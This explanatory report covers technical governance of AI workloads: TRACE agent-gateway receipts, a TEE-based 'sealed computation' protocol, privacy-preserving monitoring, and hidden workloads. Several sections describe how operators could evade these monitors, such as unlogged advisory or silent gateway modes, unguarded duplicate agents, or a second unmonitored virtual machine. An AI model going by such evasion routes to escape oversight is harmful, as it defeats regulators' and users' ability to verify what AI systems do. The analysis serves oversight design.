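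Siddique (2026), who leads TRACE at OPAQUE, describes it more carefully in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* than the company's announcement does. He writes that a record currently covers only the gateway: the tools the agent called, the policy decisions and the policy the gateway had loaded. It doesn't cover the server that runs the tool, so if the payment service received an order for 400 euros and paid 4,000, the record would correctly show an approved call for 400. He adds that attestation doesn't prove the policy is the right one and assumes nobody has physical possession of the machine.

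The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) is for a payment agent and includes a hash of the weights of one of Anthropic's Claude models. A gateway couldn't calculate that hash if the model ran on Anthropic's servers, so somebody else would have to vouch for it.

An auditor also has to read the record's fields after checking the signature, because the gateway has three modes. Enforcing mode, the default, blocks forbidden calls. Advisory mode logs them but lets them through, and silent mode neither blocks nor logs anything. The gateway's automatic setting also falls back to software alone if it finds no suitable hardware. The instructions for new users combine advisory mode with software alone, which is sensible for a trial but makes the resulting record nearly useless to an outsider. The TRACE format has fields for the mode and the platform, so the auditor can insist on "enforce" and real hardware.

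Siddique wrote in July that work on posting each record to a public log was still under way. Such a log would make it hard for the company to replace or withdraw a record later, but it wouldn't contain records that the company never posted.

Whoever controls the format can decide what counts as proof. The Linux Foundation (2026) promises governance that no single vendor dominates. Its statement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mention of the coalition. Siddique proposes keeping the format open while companies charge to vouch for records. He concedes that this would bring back some of the concentration of trust that an open format is meant to avoid. The foundation cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems download software too, so this is weak evidence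 of how many companies use TRACE.

### Sealed computation

A regulator might want to know when, where and on which chips a model produced an answer, but the operator may refuse to publish its software. Sealed computation is a protocol proposed for this situation. The operator's private workload shares a TEE with the embassy, a small open-source component that controls the workload's connections. The user trusts the embassy but not the workload.

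1. The user encrypts a question so that decrypting it takes two keys, one from the workload and one from the embassy. The question includes a nonce.
2. The workload asks the embassy to seal it. The embassy cuts all the workload's connections except the one to itself.
3. The embassy gives the workload the missing key and a signed statement of the time, the location and the system's measurements.
4. The workload decrypts the question, computes an answer and sends the embassy a hash of it.
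5. The embassy restores the connections and signs a second statement, with the hash and the new time and location.
6. The workload sends the user the answer and both statements. The user checks the signatures, the nonce and the measurements, and compares the answer with the hash.

The workload couldn't read the question before step 2, so it couldn't pass it to another computer, and it can't change the answer after step 4 without breaking the match with the hash. Any work it did on this question therefore happened inside the seal.

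The embassy observes the seal and not the computation, so its statements give only upper bounds:

- **Time.** If the seal lasted from 10:00:00 to 10:01:30, the computation took at most 90 seconds. The workload may have finished in two seconds and then waited.
- **Place.** The embassy exchanges signals with servers whose locations are known. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the machine is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond. A slow network makes the machine seem farther away but never closer. Several servers together narrow the area.
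- **Hardware.** The embassy can list the chips in its environment. If there is one H100, the workload used at most one H100, and it may not have used it at all.

A workload could also return an answer stored in it beforehand. If the operator guessed the question, another data centre could have computed the answer a week earlier. The bounds are therefore more informative for questions that nobody could predict.

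Blocking incoming data is enough to show where an answer came from. To protect a confidential question, the embassy also has to block outgoing data. In the strongest version, it resets the workload's memory to its state before the seal, which erases the question so the workload can't leak it later.

The protocol assumes that outsiders have reviewed the embassy and the operating system beneath it, and that the workload can't break out of its isolation. It also needs a trustworthy clock, because an operator who could slow the embassy's clock would make signals seem to return sooner and the machine appear closer to the servers than it was. The hardware must also be uncompromised, but the designers expect that capable states already know ways to break TEEs. No tests of the design have been published yet. The protocol also lets an operator run the same workload unsealed whenever nobody needs a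 certificate, which makes it easier to adopt but limits what a regulator can learn from it.

### Monitoring without reading users' chats

Gloria Z argues that governments don't have to choose between privacy and preventing misuse. She wrote her analysis as a project for the technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose views it doesn't necessarily represent.

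She proposes regulating how the software handles requests. A program in a TEE could send every request through safety filters and access controls and log how much computation it used. A second private system could judge the requests that the filters flagged. An auditor would examine the program and its attestation without seeing anyone's conversations. Age limits could work similarly if another organization confirmed that a user was old enough without revealing who they were.

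She also argues that companies have a commercial reason to build much of what a regulator needs. Apple, WhatsApp and Google already use TEEs in AI products to convince customers that the companies can't read their messages, and the customer's app checks almost the same evidence that an auditor would. But the companies have little reason to make these systems withstand a hostile government, and she expects an attacker to look first for careless lapses such as skipped checks and old firmware.

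An international agreement might require an operator to declare every AI workload in its data centre. Inspectors would then have to verify that the declarations were accurate, that the declared workloads followed the rules, and that the list was complete. Attestation helps with the first two checks if the inspectors trust the hardware and have reviewed the software, but it helps much less with showing that the list is complete.

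### Workloads that leave no receipt

Gloria Z gives the example of an operator who starts a second protected virtual machine on the same server. The first machine runs the approved program and has perfect attestations, while the second runs another model without any monitoring. Because the hardware isolates the two machines from each other, the first can't detect or report the second.

Even a small hidden share of a large data centre could matter. With 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, 1 percent of the capacity is

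10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second.

A treaty proposed by MIRI sets a strict threshold of 10^24 operations. The hidden share would reach that threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Gloria Z estimates roughly 100 days and calls the calculation very rough.

None of the receipt designs prevents this either. A developer with Proof-of-Guardrail can run an unguarded copy of the agent for users who never ask for a proof. The company can run a second payment agent that calls its tools directly, so TRACE's gateway never counts the calls. Numbering the receipts, chaining them and posting them to a public log protect a series that the company has started, but the company can run a second workload without starting a series for it.

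An outsider can still detect or prevent the omission by controlling something the second workload needs. A user can ignore any answer without a proof. The bank can refuse any order without a receipt, and it keeps its own list of payments. If its statement shows 43 payments and the company has 42 receipts, the auditor knows a receipt is missing.

A regulator who worries about what a model does inside the operator's own buildings has no such list. If the operator's staff use an unmonitored copy to write malicious software, no bank or customer is there to ask for a receipt. Gloria Z discusses several sources of independent evidence:

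| Evidence | What it could reveal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | More computation than the operator declared | The same counters can leak secrets from a TEE |
| Power and network meters | Activity that doesn't match the declarations, since training and answering questions have different patterns | She is unsure how much detail they can provide |
| Memory challenges, in which a GPU must quickly compute something from the declared model's weights | That the declared model isn't in the GPU's memory | The timing has to be strict enough to rule out fetching the weights from elsewhere |
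| Repeating randomly chosen computations | A false declaration | It finds hidden work only if inspectors also see all the traffic |

An operator would have to deceive all of these at once with a consistent story, which is harder than deceiving any one of them. Even so, Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems that have no settled design.

Releasing the key to encrypted weights only to monitored workloads could also work if the operator bought the model and the seller never supplied an unencrypted copy. An operator that trained the model itself probably had unencrypted weights at some point, and the regulator would have to establish that no unencrypted copy survived.
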